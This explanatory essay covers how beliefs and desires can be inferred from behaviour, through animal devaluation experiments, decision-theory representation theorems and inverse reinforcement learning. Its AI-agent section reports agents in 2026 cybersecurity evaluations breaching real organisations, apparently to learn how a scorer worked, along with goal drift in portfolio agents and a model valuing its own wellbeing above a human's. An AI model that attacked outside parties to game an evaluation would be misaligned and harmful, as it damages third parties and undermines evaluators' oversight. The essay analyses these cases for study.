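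Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the food became aversive, and others made 500. Afterwards, the rats with 100 pressed less, while those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. By the desire criterion, a desire for the food explains the pressing after 100 rewards but not after 500. This conclusion applies only to the pressing, since a rat can have a strong aversion to a food and still press for it out of habit.

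*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains the effect of long training with a simulated agent that can both plan and use stored values. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing the lever and then entering the food tray, and poisoning the food changes this reward to −1. The agent plans only when the expected improvement in its choice is worth the time planning takes. After long training, its stored values have settled, so planning is rarely worth the time and the agent keeps pressing the lever even after the food is poisoned.

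The effect is less dependable than the simulation suggests. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained rats extensively on two levers that earned different foods, and the rats still responded to a change in a food's value. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found the effect in people in 2009, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it. So we can't infer that an action has become a habit just from how often an agent has performed it.

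A second action makes the test more informative. In a 1985 experiment that Blaisdell describes, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to earn sugar solution and food pellets, one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. When they poisoned one reward, the rats worked less at the action that had earned it but not at the other. A sluggish or frightened rat would have slowed down at both. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* compared each mouse with itself. On one day, the mice had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had worked for, and on another day they had 45 minutes with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other.

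The test can also miss a desire that is there. Suppose rats learn, while hungry, to work for pellets with one action and for liquid sucrose with another, and the experimenter then makes them thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that they favour the sucrose only if they have already drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson warn that someone who didn't know this would see rats without that experience fail to favour the sucrose and conclude that they were acting from habit, when in fact thirst had not yet changed how much they valued it.

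### Breaking the link between the action and the food

Experimenters test for an instrumental belief by continuing to reward the action while also giving the same food away free. Stopping the food would not distinguish a belief from a habit, because a habit also fades without reward. When free food is added, pressing still brings food as often as before, so Thorndike's theory predicts no decline, but a rat that knows it can get pellets without working has less reason to press. When Colwill and Rescorla gave away one of two rewards, their rats worked less at the action that earned it and just as hard at the other.

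This result has other possible explanations. A rat given free pellets may be full, which changes its desire and not its belief, so the experimenter should test it again when it is hungry. A Q-learner would also slow down eventually, because it would learn from experience that doing nothing also earns pellets. The test is strongest when behaviour changes as soon as the animal has the new information.

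A harsher version reverses the link, so that food arrives only if the animal does *not* respond. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signals food. It pecked at the stimulus, but pecking now cancelled the food. After many trials without food it stopped pecking, so the food returned and the bird started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

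Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had argued that such animals could still have beliefs and desires. Chicks in a similar experiment still got food on about 30% of trials while approaching the bowl, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered that this doesn't explain the pigeon, which resumed pecking after it had been getting food by *not* pecking. This seems a good answer for the pigeon. They also conceded that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has beliefs and desires, since someone who thinks it does can always adjust some other assumption.

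### Three agents in one maze

A small maze shows what each test can detect. A robot stands at a junction where the left path leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the right path leads to a room with a reward of 2. Walking gives no reward and the discount factor is 0.9, so turning left has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and turning right has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A planner, a Q-learner and an agent with a successor representation (a stored forecast of which places it will visit) all learn these values and turn right.

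An experimenter now sets the reward in the right-hand room to 0 and carries each robot straight there, so that it finds no reward without having walked the path. She then returns it to the junction and lets it choose once.

The planner has changed the entry for that room in its reward table. It recalculates the value of turning right as 0.9 × 0 = 0 and goes left. The successor-representation agent still expects 0.9 discounted visits to the right-hand room after a right turn, but it multiplies them by the new reward of 0 and also goes left. The Q-learner has learned that collecting in that room is worth 0, but it stores the value of turning right at the junction as a separate number. That number is still 1.8, so it goes right, like the rats after 500 rewarded presses.

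For the next test, the experimenter restores the original reward and the agents relearn the original values. She then swaps where the two paths lead and corrects the planner's transition table to match. Turning left is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the planner, so it goes left. The other two agents have no transition table to correct, so they turn right, arrive in the wrong room and collect 1.

| Agent | Values of left and right after training | With the right reward at 0 | With the paths swapped |
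|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.9 and 1.8: goes right | 0.9 and 0: goes left | 1.8 and 0.9: goes left |
| Q-learner | 0.9 and 1.8: goes right | 0.9 and 1.8: goes right | 0.9 and 1.8: goes right |
| Successor representation | 0.9 and 1.8: goes right | 0.9 and 0: goes left | 0.9 and 1.8: goes right |

The experimenter could correct the successor representation by hand in a maze this small, but in a large building, swapping one corridor would change the forecast for every place whose usual route runs through it.

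Changing the reward therefore can't distinguish the planner from the successor-representation agent, and a rat that stops pressing for poisoned food could be like either. A planner without information about the swap would also turn right, so failing the second test is evidence against a transition model only if the agent had that information.

### People in the two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) looked for planning and habit in the same people at the same time. Seventeen people each played a game of 201 rounds. In each round they chose between two symbols, which took them to one of two coloured screens, where they chose again for a chance to win money. One symbol had a 70% chance of leading to the first screen, and the other had a 70% chance of leading to the second. The chance of winning with each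 final option changed slowly, so players always had something to learn.

The informative rounds are those with an unusual transition. Suppose a player picks the symbol that usually leads to the pink screen, but lands on the blue screen and wins. A player acting from habit would favour the same symbol again because a win followed it. A player who uses the transition probabilities should favour the *other* symbol, which leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the estimated value of the blue screen by 0.1, it adds only 0.03 to the value of the symbol she picked and 0.07 to the value of the other.

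The players showed both patterns. They tended to repeat a choice that had paid off, but this depended on whether the transition had been common. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17 people, the effect that indicates planning was positive in 10, and both were positive in 7. In a model that mixed the two methods, the median weights were 61% for stored values and 39% for planning. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had linked only to model-free learning, reflected both methods in proportions that matched each person's choices.

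A low planning weight doesn't show that someone can't plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found through simulation that planning earns no more than habit in the original game, so players have little reason to make the effort. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns that changing the structure of the game can change which choices planning and habit predict, so researchers can't assume the original interpretation applies to a new version.

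Choices that look planned can also come from a learned rule. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan argued in 2015 that a player who learns "after a win on blue, choose the second symbol" will look like a planner without calculating anything from the transitions. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a neural network with a memory by model-free reinforcement learning, then froze its connections and had it play the game. Its choices followed the planner's pattern. The network may have learned to plan in its memory or just learned a good rule, but we can't tell which from the pattern of its choices.

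Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people tests similar to the two maze tests. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the procedure. People first learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again without the first pictures and with one change. In one condition the rewards switched places, and in the other, the third pictures switched places and kept their rewards. Finally, people chose between the two first pictures.

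The correct choice reverses in both conditions, and a planner should adapt to both equally well. Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to the changed rewards than to the changed sequence, as a successor representation predicts. People could use the new rewards, so they were not relying only on stored values. But they had more trouble working out what a new fact about the middle of the sequence meant for a choice at its beginning.

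### Similar tests on language-model agents

An experimenter can describe a change to a language model in one sentence of its instructions, which makes such tests easy to set up but harder to interpret. Two recent evaluations come close to the animal tests, but neither makes an outcome worthless and then tests what the agent chooses without feedback.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a grid with a goal to reach, then rearranged the grid in ways that kept the task equally hard. The agent's performance held up, as expected if it was guided by the goal rather than a memorized route. It also coped with tasks with instrumental goals, but irrelevant features that looked like goals did affect it. The evaluation began with ordinary tests of ability, because an agent that keeps failing may want the goal but lack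 the skill to reach it.

Misleading cues affect people too. In an experiment Blaisdell describes, people learned to press one key to get a picture of a coin and another to get a picture of a star. When the screen turned a colour they had previously seen with the coin, they pressed the coin key much more often, although the colour changed neither the coin's value nor how to get it. An experimenter who alters a reward therefore has to keep the surrounding cues the same.

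*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, changed the goal itself. Its agents managed simulated share portfolios and faced a switch between goals such as maximizing profit and minimizing emissions. When asked for their goal at the end, some agents gave a drifted one. When the switch was the only pressure on them, the drifted goal was nearly always a mixture of the two goals, and only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal outright. The agents' answers generally matched their behaviour.

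An agent that still buys for profit after the switch behaves like a rat that has been rewarded for 500 presses. But its earlier trades may still be in the text it reads before each decision, and it may take them as evidence of what the client wants. It would then have a false belief about the client, which a clear statement might correct. Deleting the old trades while keeping the new instruction would help separate the two explanations.

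In a closer copy of the rat experiment, an agent would have two tools, one that produces traffic reports and one that produces weather reports, and would use both for a while. A separate message would then mention that the client no longer reads the traffic reports. If the agent produced fewer traffic reports but as many weather reports as before, its behaviour would depend on the value of the reports. The message should contain only the fact, because "Stop producing traffic reports" would test whether the agent follows instructions.

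### When a wrong aim and a wrong belief look alike

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for an aim that its designers didn't intend. The standard example is from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

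The behaviour of these agents is naturally explained by a desire to reach the end, but it also fits a desire for the coin combined with a firm belief that coins are always at the end. The second explanation seems strained when the coin is in plain view, though a network that never had to look for coins in training may not detect them. The two explanations can be tested by watching what the agent does when it reaches the wall and finds no coin. An agent with the false belief should go back and look for the coin, while an agent that wanted to reach the end has no reason to.

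Even this prediction assumes that the agent can notice when an expectation has failed. A frozen policy without memory can't revise anything, so its failure to turn back wouldn't be evidence of what it wanted. The question of what it wanted may also have no answer, because the network may only map images of the level to movements, with no separate belief about coins or desire for walls.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, states that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one while holding the other steady, so it works only to the extent that the experimenter can do both.

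In 2026 this became a practical problem for AI developers. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

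A misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real organisation, but not why the model would attack it. There are at least two possible reasons. The model might misidentify the organisation as part of the exercise, or it might correctly identify it as real but prioritise its task. Accurate information about the target could prevent the attack only in the first case.

METR's conclusion about the scorer suggests a test of the desire. In a sealed copy of the evaluation, researchers could give the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If the agents' aim was to find out how it worked, they should lose most of their interest in breaking in, as a rat loses interest in sugar solution after drinking its fill. If they wanted the answer keys, they should still try to break in. To test the belief, researchers could give the agents good evidence that the target is real, without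 forbidding anything. The result would still be hard to interpret if the agents suspected they were in a test, because they might not believe the evidence.

### A checklist

Before any of these tests, the experimenter should check that the agent can do the task. During the choice, she should withhold outcomes so the agent can't learn the answer by trial and error.

| What to change | What to hold fixed | If the agent adapts at once | If it carries on as before |
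|---|---|---|---|
| The value of one outcome, away from the action that earns it | The route to the outcome, the surrounding cues, and the value of a second outcome | This rules out stored action values as the only cause, but not a successor representation | This counts against a desire for the outcome only if the agent has registered the new value |
| Whether the action is needed, by giving the outcome away free | How often the action pays, and how much the agent wants the outcome | This rules out a habit that depends only on past rewards for the action | This counts against an instrumental belief only if the agent has noticed the free supply |
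| Where a path leads, with the news given away from the starting point | The reward in each place | This rules out both stored action values and an uncorrected successor representation | This rules out a planner that has the new information, but not one that lacks it |
| A fact in a language agent's instructions, such as whether a target is real | Its orders, and everything else it reads | This rules out an aim that the agent would pursue whatever the fact | This rules out a false belief as the whole cause, if the agent accepted the correction |

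## Inferring beliefs and desires from choices alone

The experiments on rats and robots require someone to alter the agent's outcomes or correct its facts. Often we can only observe choices, such as what a shop's customers bought or which orders a general gave. Economists and philosophers have worked out how much we could infer from such a record about an agent's beliefs and desires, even if it included every choice the agent *would* make.

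Frank Ramsey found the basic method for inferring beliefs and desires from choices in 1926. Suppose that Ann prefers cake to an apple, and that a coin toss will decide which she gets. If she doesn't mind whether the cake goes with heads or tails, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between getting an orange for certain and tossing the coin for cake or an apple, she values the orange halfway between the two, so we can assign cake a value of 1, the orange 0.5 and the apple 0. We can use these values to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between the orange and a ticket that gets her cake if it rains tomorrow and an apple if it doesn't, she gives rain a probability of 0.5.

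The last step assumes that Ann values cake equally on wet and dry days. If cake cheers her up more in the rain, she may value the ticket highly even though she thinks rain is unlikely.

### What Savage proved

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage turned this method into a theorem. He described a choice in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state settles everything the agent is unsure about, a consequence is what she ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability function *P* and a utility function *u* such that she weakly prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

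Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*g*(*s*))

where the sums run over all the states *s*. (His full version has an integral, because his axioms require infinitely many states.) Only one *P* will do, and only one *u*, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. This looks like exactly what an observer needs: one set of beliefs and one set of desires, obtained from choices alone.

The uniqueness depends on writing *u*(*f*(*s*)), so that the worth of a consequence doesn't depend on the state in which the agent gets it. Suppose the delivery robot gives a probability of 0.5 each to the customer being in and being out, and going to her flat is worth 10 if she is in and 6 if she is out. The expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.25 that she is in and 0.75 that she is out, and the same results are worth 20 and 4 respectively. The expected utility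 is still 8, since 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8.

The second description halves the probability of the first state and doubles every utility in it, then multiplies the probability of the second state by 1.5 and divides every utility in it by 1.5. These changes cancel out, so every act keeps the same expected utility. If waiting at the depot was worth 4 in the first state and 9 in the second, its expected utility was 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5. The utilities are now 8 and 6, and 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 is still 6.5. We therefore cannot tell from any choice the robot makes whether it thinks the customer is equally likely to be in or out, or thinks she is probably out but cares more about what happens when she is in.

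Savage's theorem rules out the second description by requiring each consequence to have the same utility in every state. If leaving the parcel with a neighbour is worth 6 in both states under the first description, it is worth 12 in one and 4 in the other under the second. But this requirement only restricts how we describe the agent, and the agent's real utilities may still differ between states.

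Traders use the same rescaling on purpose. Suppose an investor thinks a boom and a recession are equally likely, and a pound is worth twice as much to her in a recession. She will pay twice as much for a promise of £1 in a recession as for a promise of £1 in a boom. A trader can describe her as valuing every pound equally and giving the recession a probability of 2/3. Traders call such figures risk-neutral probabilities and use them to price options, knowing they aren't forecasts.

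### The surgeon's wife

This matters to anyone who wants to use what an agent knows, but not to someone who only wants to predict its choices. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith may be a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants to learn his estimate of her chances before deciding whether to have the operation. A decision theorist therefore offers him bets on the result.

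Suppose Mr Smith gives her an even chance of surviving, and would become more cautious with money if she died. Baccelli represents this by letting a sum *x* have a utility of *x* if she lives and √*x* if she dies. He then compares a bet on her death with a bet on her surviving in a particular way, which Mr Smith gives a probability of 0.1. With a prize of 100, the bet on survival is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of 9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. His choice with the large prize suggests he thinks her death is the less likely of the two events, and his choice with the small prize suggests the opposite. One of Savage's axioms requires his preference between the two bets to be the same whatever the prize, so the decision theorist can at least tell that something is wrong.

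Another of Baccelli's husbands would give up all worldly concerns if his wife died, and would rather not have the money. He would therefore rather bet on something impossible, and win nothing, than bet on her death. The method then ranks her death as less likely than something impossible, although he gives it a probability of 1/3. This breaks a different axiom.

A milder change in how Mr Smith values money would violate none of Savage's axioms. Suppose he thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of surviving, and money would be worth half as much to him without her. A prize of 100 is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him if it depends on her survival and 0.5 × 50 = 25 if it depends on her death. Because the first prize is worth twice as much to him as the second, Savage's method wrongly attributes to him the belief that she has a 2/3 chance of surviving.

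The decision theorist could ask Mr Smith what he believes, but economists have traditionally preferred to infer beliefs from choices, partly to make sure they find the beliefs people act on. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's solution uses hypothetical preferences. Mr Smith can't choose whether his wife lives, but he can say how he would rank being a widower with 100 against being married with 20, or how he would rank gambles between such outcomes with stated odds. From his answers, the decision theorist can work out how much less money would mean to him without her, and correct for this when inferring his beliefs from his bets.

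Jacques Drèze studied cases where the agent can influence the result. If Mr Smith were performing his wife's operation himself, the effort he put into it would be some evidence of how much her survival matters to him. Baccelli later argued that the problem can be solved even when the agent has no such influence.

### Turning beliefs into desires

In the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, beliefs and desires are even more intermixed. Broome (1990) explains it for economists in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would like them to be true. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that its worth to the swimmer depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and that the worth of swimming with cramp depends on how likely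 she thinks she is to drown. In the version of the theory that uses the mathematician Ethan Bolker's axioms, every consequence depends on further possibilities in this way, so none has a worth independent of beliefs.

The value of a proposition, *V*, is the average of the values of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. It is easier to work with *Q*, which is the proposition's probability, *P*, times *V*, because *Q* adds in the same way as *P*. If two propositions can't both be true, the *P* of "one or the other" is the sum of their *P*s, and its *Q* is the sum of their *Q*s. We can therefore draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin to the point (*P*, *Q*). The arrow's slope, *Q* ÷ *P*, is the proposition's value, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have a greater slope.

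If we turn all the arrows through the same angle, their order of steepness stays the same, as long as they all still point to the right. An arrow pointing left would give its event a negative probability. The new arrows describe the same preferences with different probabilities and values.

In an example from Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, a traveller must take the left or right path and is in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandit country worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The traveller has not yet decided, and gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25.

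Turning an arrow anticlockwise through an angle θ gives it the coordinates

*P′* = *P* cos θ − *Q* sin θ

*Q′* = *P* sin θ + *Q* cos θ

For the golden city, *P* and *Q* are both 0.25. After a turn of 30 degrees, *P′* is about 0.217 − 0.125 = 0.092 and *Q′* is about 0.125 + 0.217 = 0.342, so its value is now about 3.73. The table gives the results for every event, with the new probabilities scaled up so that they add to 1. (Scaling *P′* and *Q′* together leaves the values as they are.)

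| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Going left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Going right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

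The traveller goes left on either description. In the second, good events are less probable and the differences in value are larger, at 4 instead of 2 in Left World and about 1.45 instead of 1 in Right World. The second description also gives the traveller very odd beliefs. Each world still has a probability of 0.5, but going left is now evidence of being in Right World. The probability of Left World is about 0.25 given that the traveller goes left, and about 0.69 given that they go right.

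We can exclude the second description only if we already know that the traveller believes the path and the world are unrelated, and the traveller's ranking of events doesn't reveal that belief. Savage's theory would exclude the description, since in his theory the probabilities of states don't depend on acts. Excluding it may seem reasonable here, because taking a path doesn't change which world the traveller is in, and nobody has suggested that the choice is evidence of which world it is.

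Bolker proved exactly how much freedom there is. Two descriptions represent the same preferences if and only if

*Q′* = *aQ* + *bP*

*P′* = *cQ* + *dP*

for some numbers with *ad* − *bc* > 0, where every event keeps a positive probability and the certain event keeps a probability of 1. If *c* is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of value change. If *c* isn't 0, each event's probability is multiplied by *cV* + *d*, which depends on how good the event is. Equally good events keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Broome notes an important exception. If the agent's values have no upper or lower limit, some event will end up with a negative probability unless *c* is 0, so the probabilities can't change. In Demski's example the best event is worth only 1 and the worst −1, and anything short of a 45-degree turn in either direction will do.

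Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, find the same freedom when an agent has already acted and can only hope. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal. She prefers acceptance to a request for revision, and revision to rejection. The pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit her preferences lie along a line from pessimistic to optimistic. The more optimistic the probabilities, the smaller the rise in utility from revision to acceptance relative to the rise from rejection to revision.

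Suppose Eve gives acceptance, revision and rejection a probability of 1/3 each and values them at 1, 0 and −1. Another author gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and values them at 1, 0 and −3, so she expects better news than Eve but dreads rejection more. Each author would be exactly as pleased to hear "it's either accepted or rejected" as to hear "they want a revision", and the two would rank all other news of this kind in the same order.

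### Why separate them at all?

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai asks why human preferences split into beliefs and values. He starts from Vladimir Nesov's observation that if we choose the zero of utility so that every outcome has a positive value, and the unit so that *Q* adds up to 1, then *Q* is itself a probability function. A pair of probability functions then represents the agent's preferences, and we can mix the two until neither is recognizably "beliefs". Dai wonders whether the split might be an accident of human evolution that other rational minds need not share.

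He has a practical reason for asking. People usually think that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should act on an idealized version of humanity's preferences. The AI would work these out partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones, while treating their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is arbitrary, it's hard to see why only beliefs should be open to correction.

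The discussion below the post contains two replies. The first is that separate beliefs are easier to update. When an agent learns something new, it has to revise its probabilities, but the utility of each complete outcome can stay the same. An agent that stored *P* and *Q* would have to revise both. The second is that separate beliefs are easier to share. If two people start from the same assumptions and trust each other, one can tell the other her conclusion without going through all the evidence. This would favour minds that differ, as far as possible, in their values rather than their beliefs. In the turned version of Demski's example, the probabilities depend on how much the traveller likes golden cities, so someone who hated cities could not use them.

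These seem good reasons for a designer, or for evolution, to keep beliefs and desires separate. But they don't help an observer tell the two apart from choices, since an agent that mixes them can make the same choices as one that separates them. Some learning also doesn't fit the distinction neatly. One commenter describes a dog that barks less after being hurt for barking. The dog may have learned that barking leads to pain, or the connections that make it bark may have weakened, and the second change is no more a change of belief than of value. A Q-learner's stored action values raise the same problem.

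The physicist Edwin Jaynes derived the rules of probability without mentioning preferences. He started from requirements on reasoning, such as that two ways of working out an answer from the same evidence should agree. On this view, beliefs should follow the evidence, so if the traveller has no evidence linking paths to worlds, the turned probabilities are unreasonable. This is a good argument about what the traveller *ought* to believe, but the turned probabilities obey Jaynes's rules as well as the originals do, so we can't conclude from those rules alone that a particular traveller doesn't hold them.

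In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't fully determine her probabilities and desires. Richard Bradley's *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats this as a precise statement of an old philosophical problem, that behaviour doesn't settle which beliefs and desires lie behind it. Bradley's solution is to also collect the agent's preferences about conditional prospects, such as the prospect that a trip will go ahead if it doesn't rain. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), he proves that a suitable ranking of these prospects fixes her probabilities completely and her desires up to a choice of scale.

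For example, suppose the two authors are each offered a coin toss in which heads means acceptance and tails means rejection. Eve values the toss at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as a revision. The optimist values it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so she prefers the revision.

But an editor doesn't decide by tossing a coin, and Jeffrey thought a main advantage of his theory was that it didn't require people to imagine impossible arrangements like this one. Broome's example is a coin that determines tomorrow's weather. Savage's theory also needs such gambles, which is why it fixes probabilities more tightly. We can narrow down an agent's beliefs by asking about situations that could never arise, but then we are relying on her answers rather than on choices she could make. Samet and Schmeidler also arrive at a single pair by comparing Eve's preferences across many possible acts, but they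 must assume that her judgements of likelihood stay the same from one act to the next.

### Agents that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility perfectly. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can describe someone as maximizing expected utility even if they don't. Similarly, we can describe a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk. In another example, Sherlock Holmes takes on all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences. The theorem still assigns Holmes his old beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that a different formula may fit the same preferences and match the agent's thinking better.

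Real people also break the rules. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a computer that costs $2,295. A special pleasure in grocery bargains could account for these choices. Meacham and Weisberg object that if we put every quirk into the utility function, utility will just be whatever is left of preference after we take out belief, and we will learn very little from the claim that people maximize it.

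The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method in which a program infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who developed early algorithms for this in 2000, noted that behaviour doesn't determine the reward function even when the agent is perfectly rational. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

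Less trivial alternatives also exist. Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada had shown in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if we give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every move from *s* to *s′*. Suppose the hall in the delivery robot's building has a Φ of 5, everywhere else has 0, and the discount factor γ is still 0.9. The robot now gets an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering the hall and loses 5 for leaving it. If it enters the hall on its first move from the depot and leaves on its second, the discounted total of these changes is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the route is as attractive as before. An observer can't tell from the robot's choices whether it likes entering the hall and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about the hall at all.

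Early methods also assumed that the agent knew how its world worked. If the robot heads for flat 30 because it wrongly thinks the corridor to flat 12 is blocked, a program with an accurate map will infer that the robot prefers flat 30.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked in 2018 what happens if we don't assume that the agent is rational. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure, flaws included, by which the agent turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to find a pair that produces it. For *any* reward function there is some planner that will do. For example, all of these fit the delivery robot:

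- It wants to deliver parcels, and it plans well but imperfectly.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- It wants exactly to perform the movements it performs, and it plans perfectly.
- It wants *not* to perform those movements, and it always picks the worst available action.

Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data doesn't rule out the last three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short, fixed piece of code to a program for the robot's policy gives a program for any of the last three. The first pair is likely to need a longer program, because it contains more information than the policy does, including which of the robot's actions were mistakes. Even if it doesn't, the programs for the other three can't be much longer than the program for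 the simplest possible pair. Yet an AI that tried to help the robot based on the fourth pair would do it a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this argument proves too much. Physicists divide what they observe into laws of nature and initial conditions, and we could construct equally silly pairs of those, such as a "law" that lists everything that happens. Yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. He also doubted that the sensible pair must be more complicated, because the shortest program for human behaviour may well use something like human desires and human planning. That is a fair point about explanation, but even if the shortest program contains something like desires, someone still has to identify which part of it is the reward.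 Negating both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Later work recovers much of the agent's reward by assuming a pattern in its mistakes. Suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where *Q* is now the action's long-run value, as in Q-learning, and β measures how reliably it picks better actions. If it goes left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time, and we know β is 1, then left is worth about 1 more than right. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch showed that when β is known, watching such an agent in one environment determines its reward except for terms like the one for liking the hall. Watching it in a second, suitably different environment can remove those terms too, leaving only a constant undetermined. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which ambiguities remain for several kinds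 of evidence, and which of them matter for a given purpose.

These results are useful, but they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because they depend on assuming what kind of mistakes the agent makes. If we don't know β, even the 73% is ambiguous, because a difference of 2 and a β of 0.5 would also produce it. We then can't tell a careful agent with a weak preference from a careless one with a strong preference.

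### Asking a language model what it prefers

A language model will answer as many questions about its preferences as anyone cares to ask. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes and made them choose one. They used 500 outcomes, each described in a short text, and asked each question in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is

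Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution, so a difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

The larger models were more consistent. Their chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A fell below 1%. The value they gave a lottery was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of the values are disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

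The consistency is evidence that the answers aren't random, but it is much less clear whether GPT-4o has those exchange rates. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected that the format forces a choice. When they allowed a neutral answer, much of the apparent preference for some nationalities over others disappeared. A small tendency that appears only when a model has to choose may still matter if someone puts the model in charge of such choices, but it is weak evidence of a settled desire.

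The wording raises a second difficulty, because the prompt presented the options as observations and asked which *implied* state of the world the model would prefer. This resembles Jeffrey's approach, in which an event's value includes everything the agent would infer from it. News that a thousand people in a country have recovered from a fatal illness might imply that many more were sick there, or that a new treatment works, and the inference could differ between countries. The lotteries don't remove this problem, since they specify the odds of each observation but not what follows from it.

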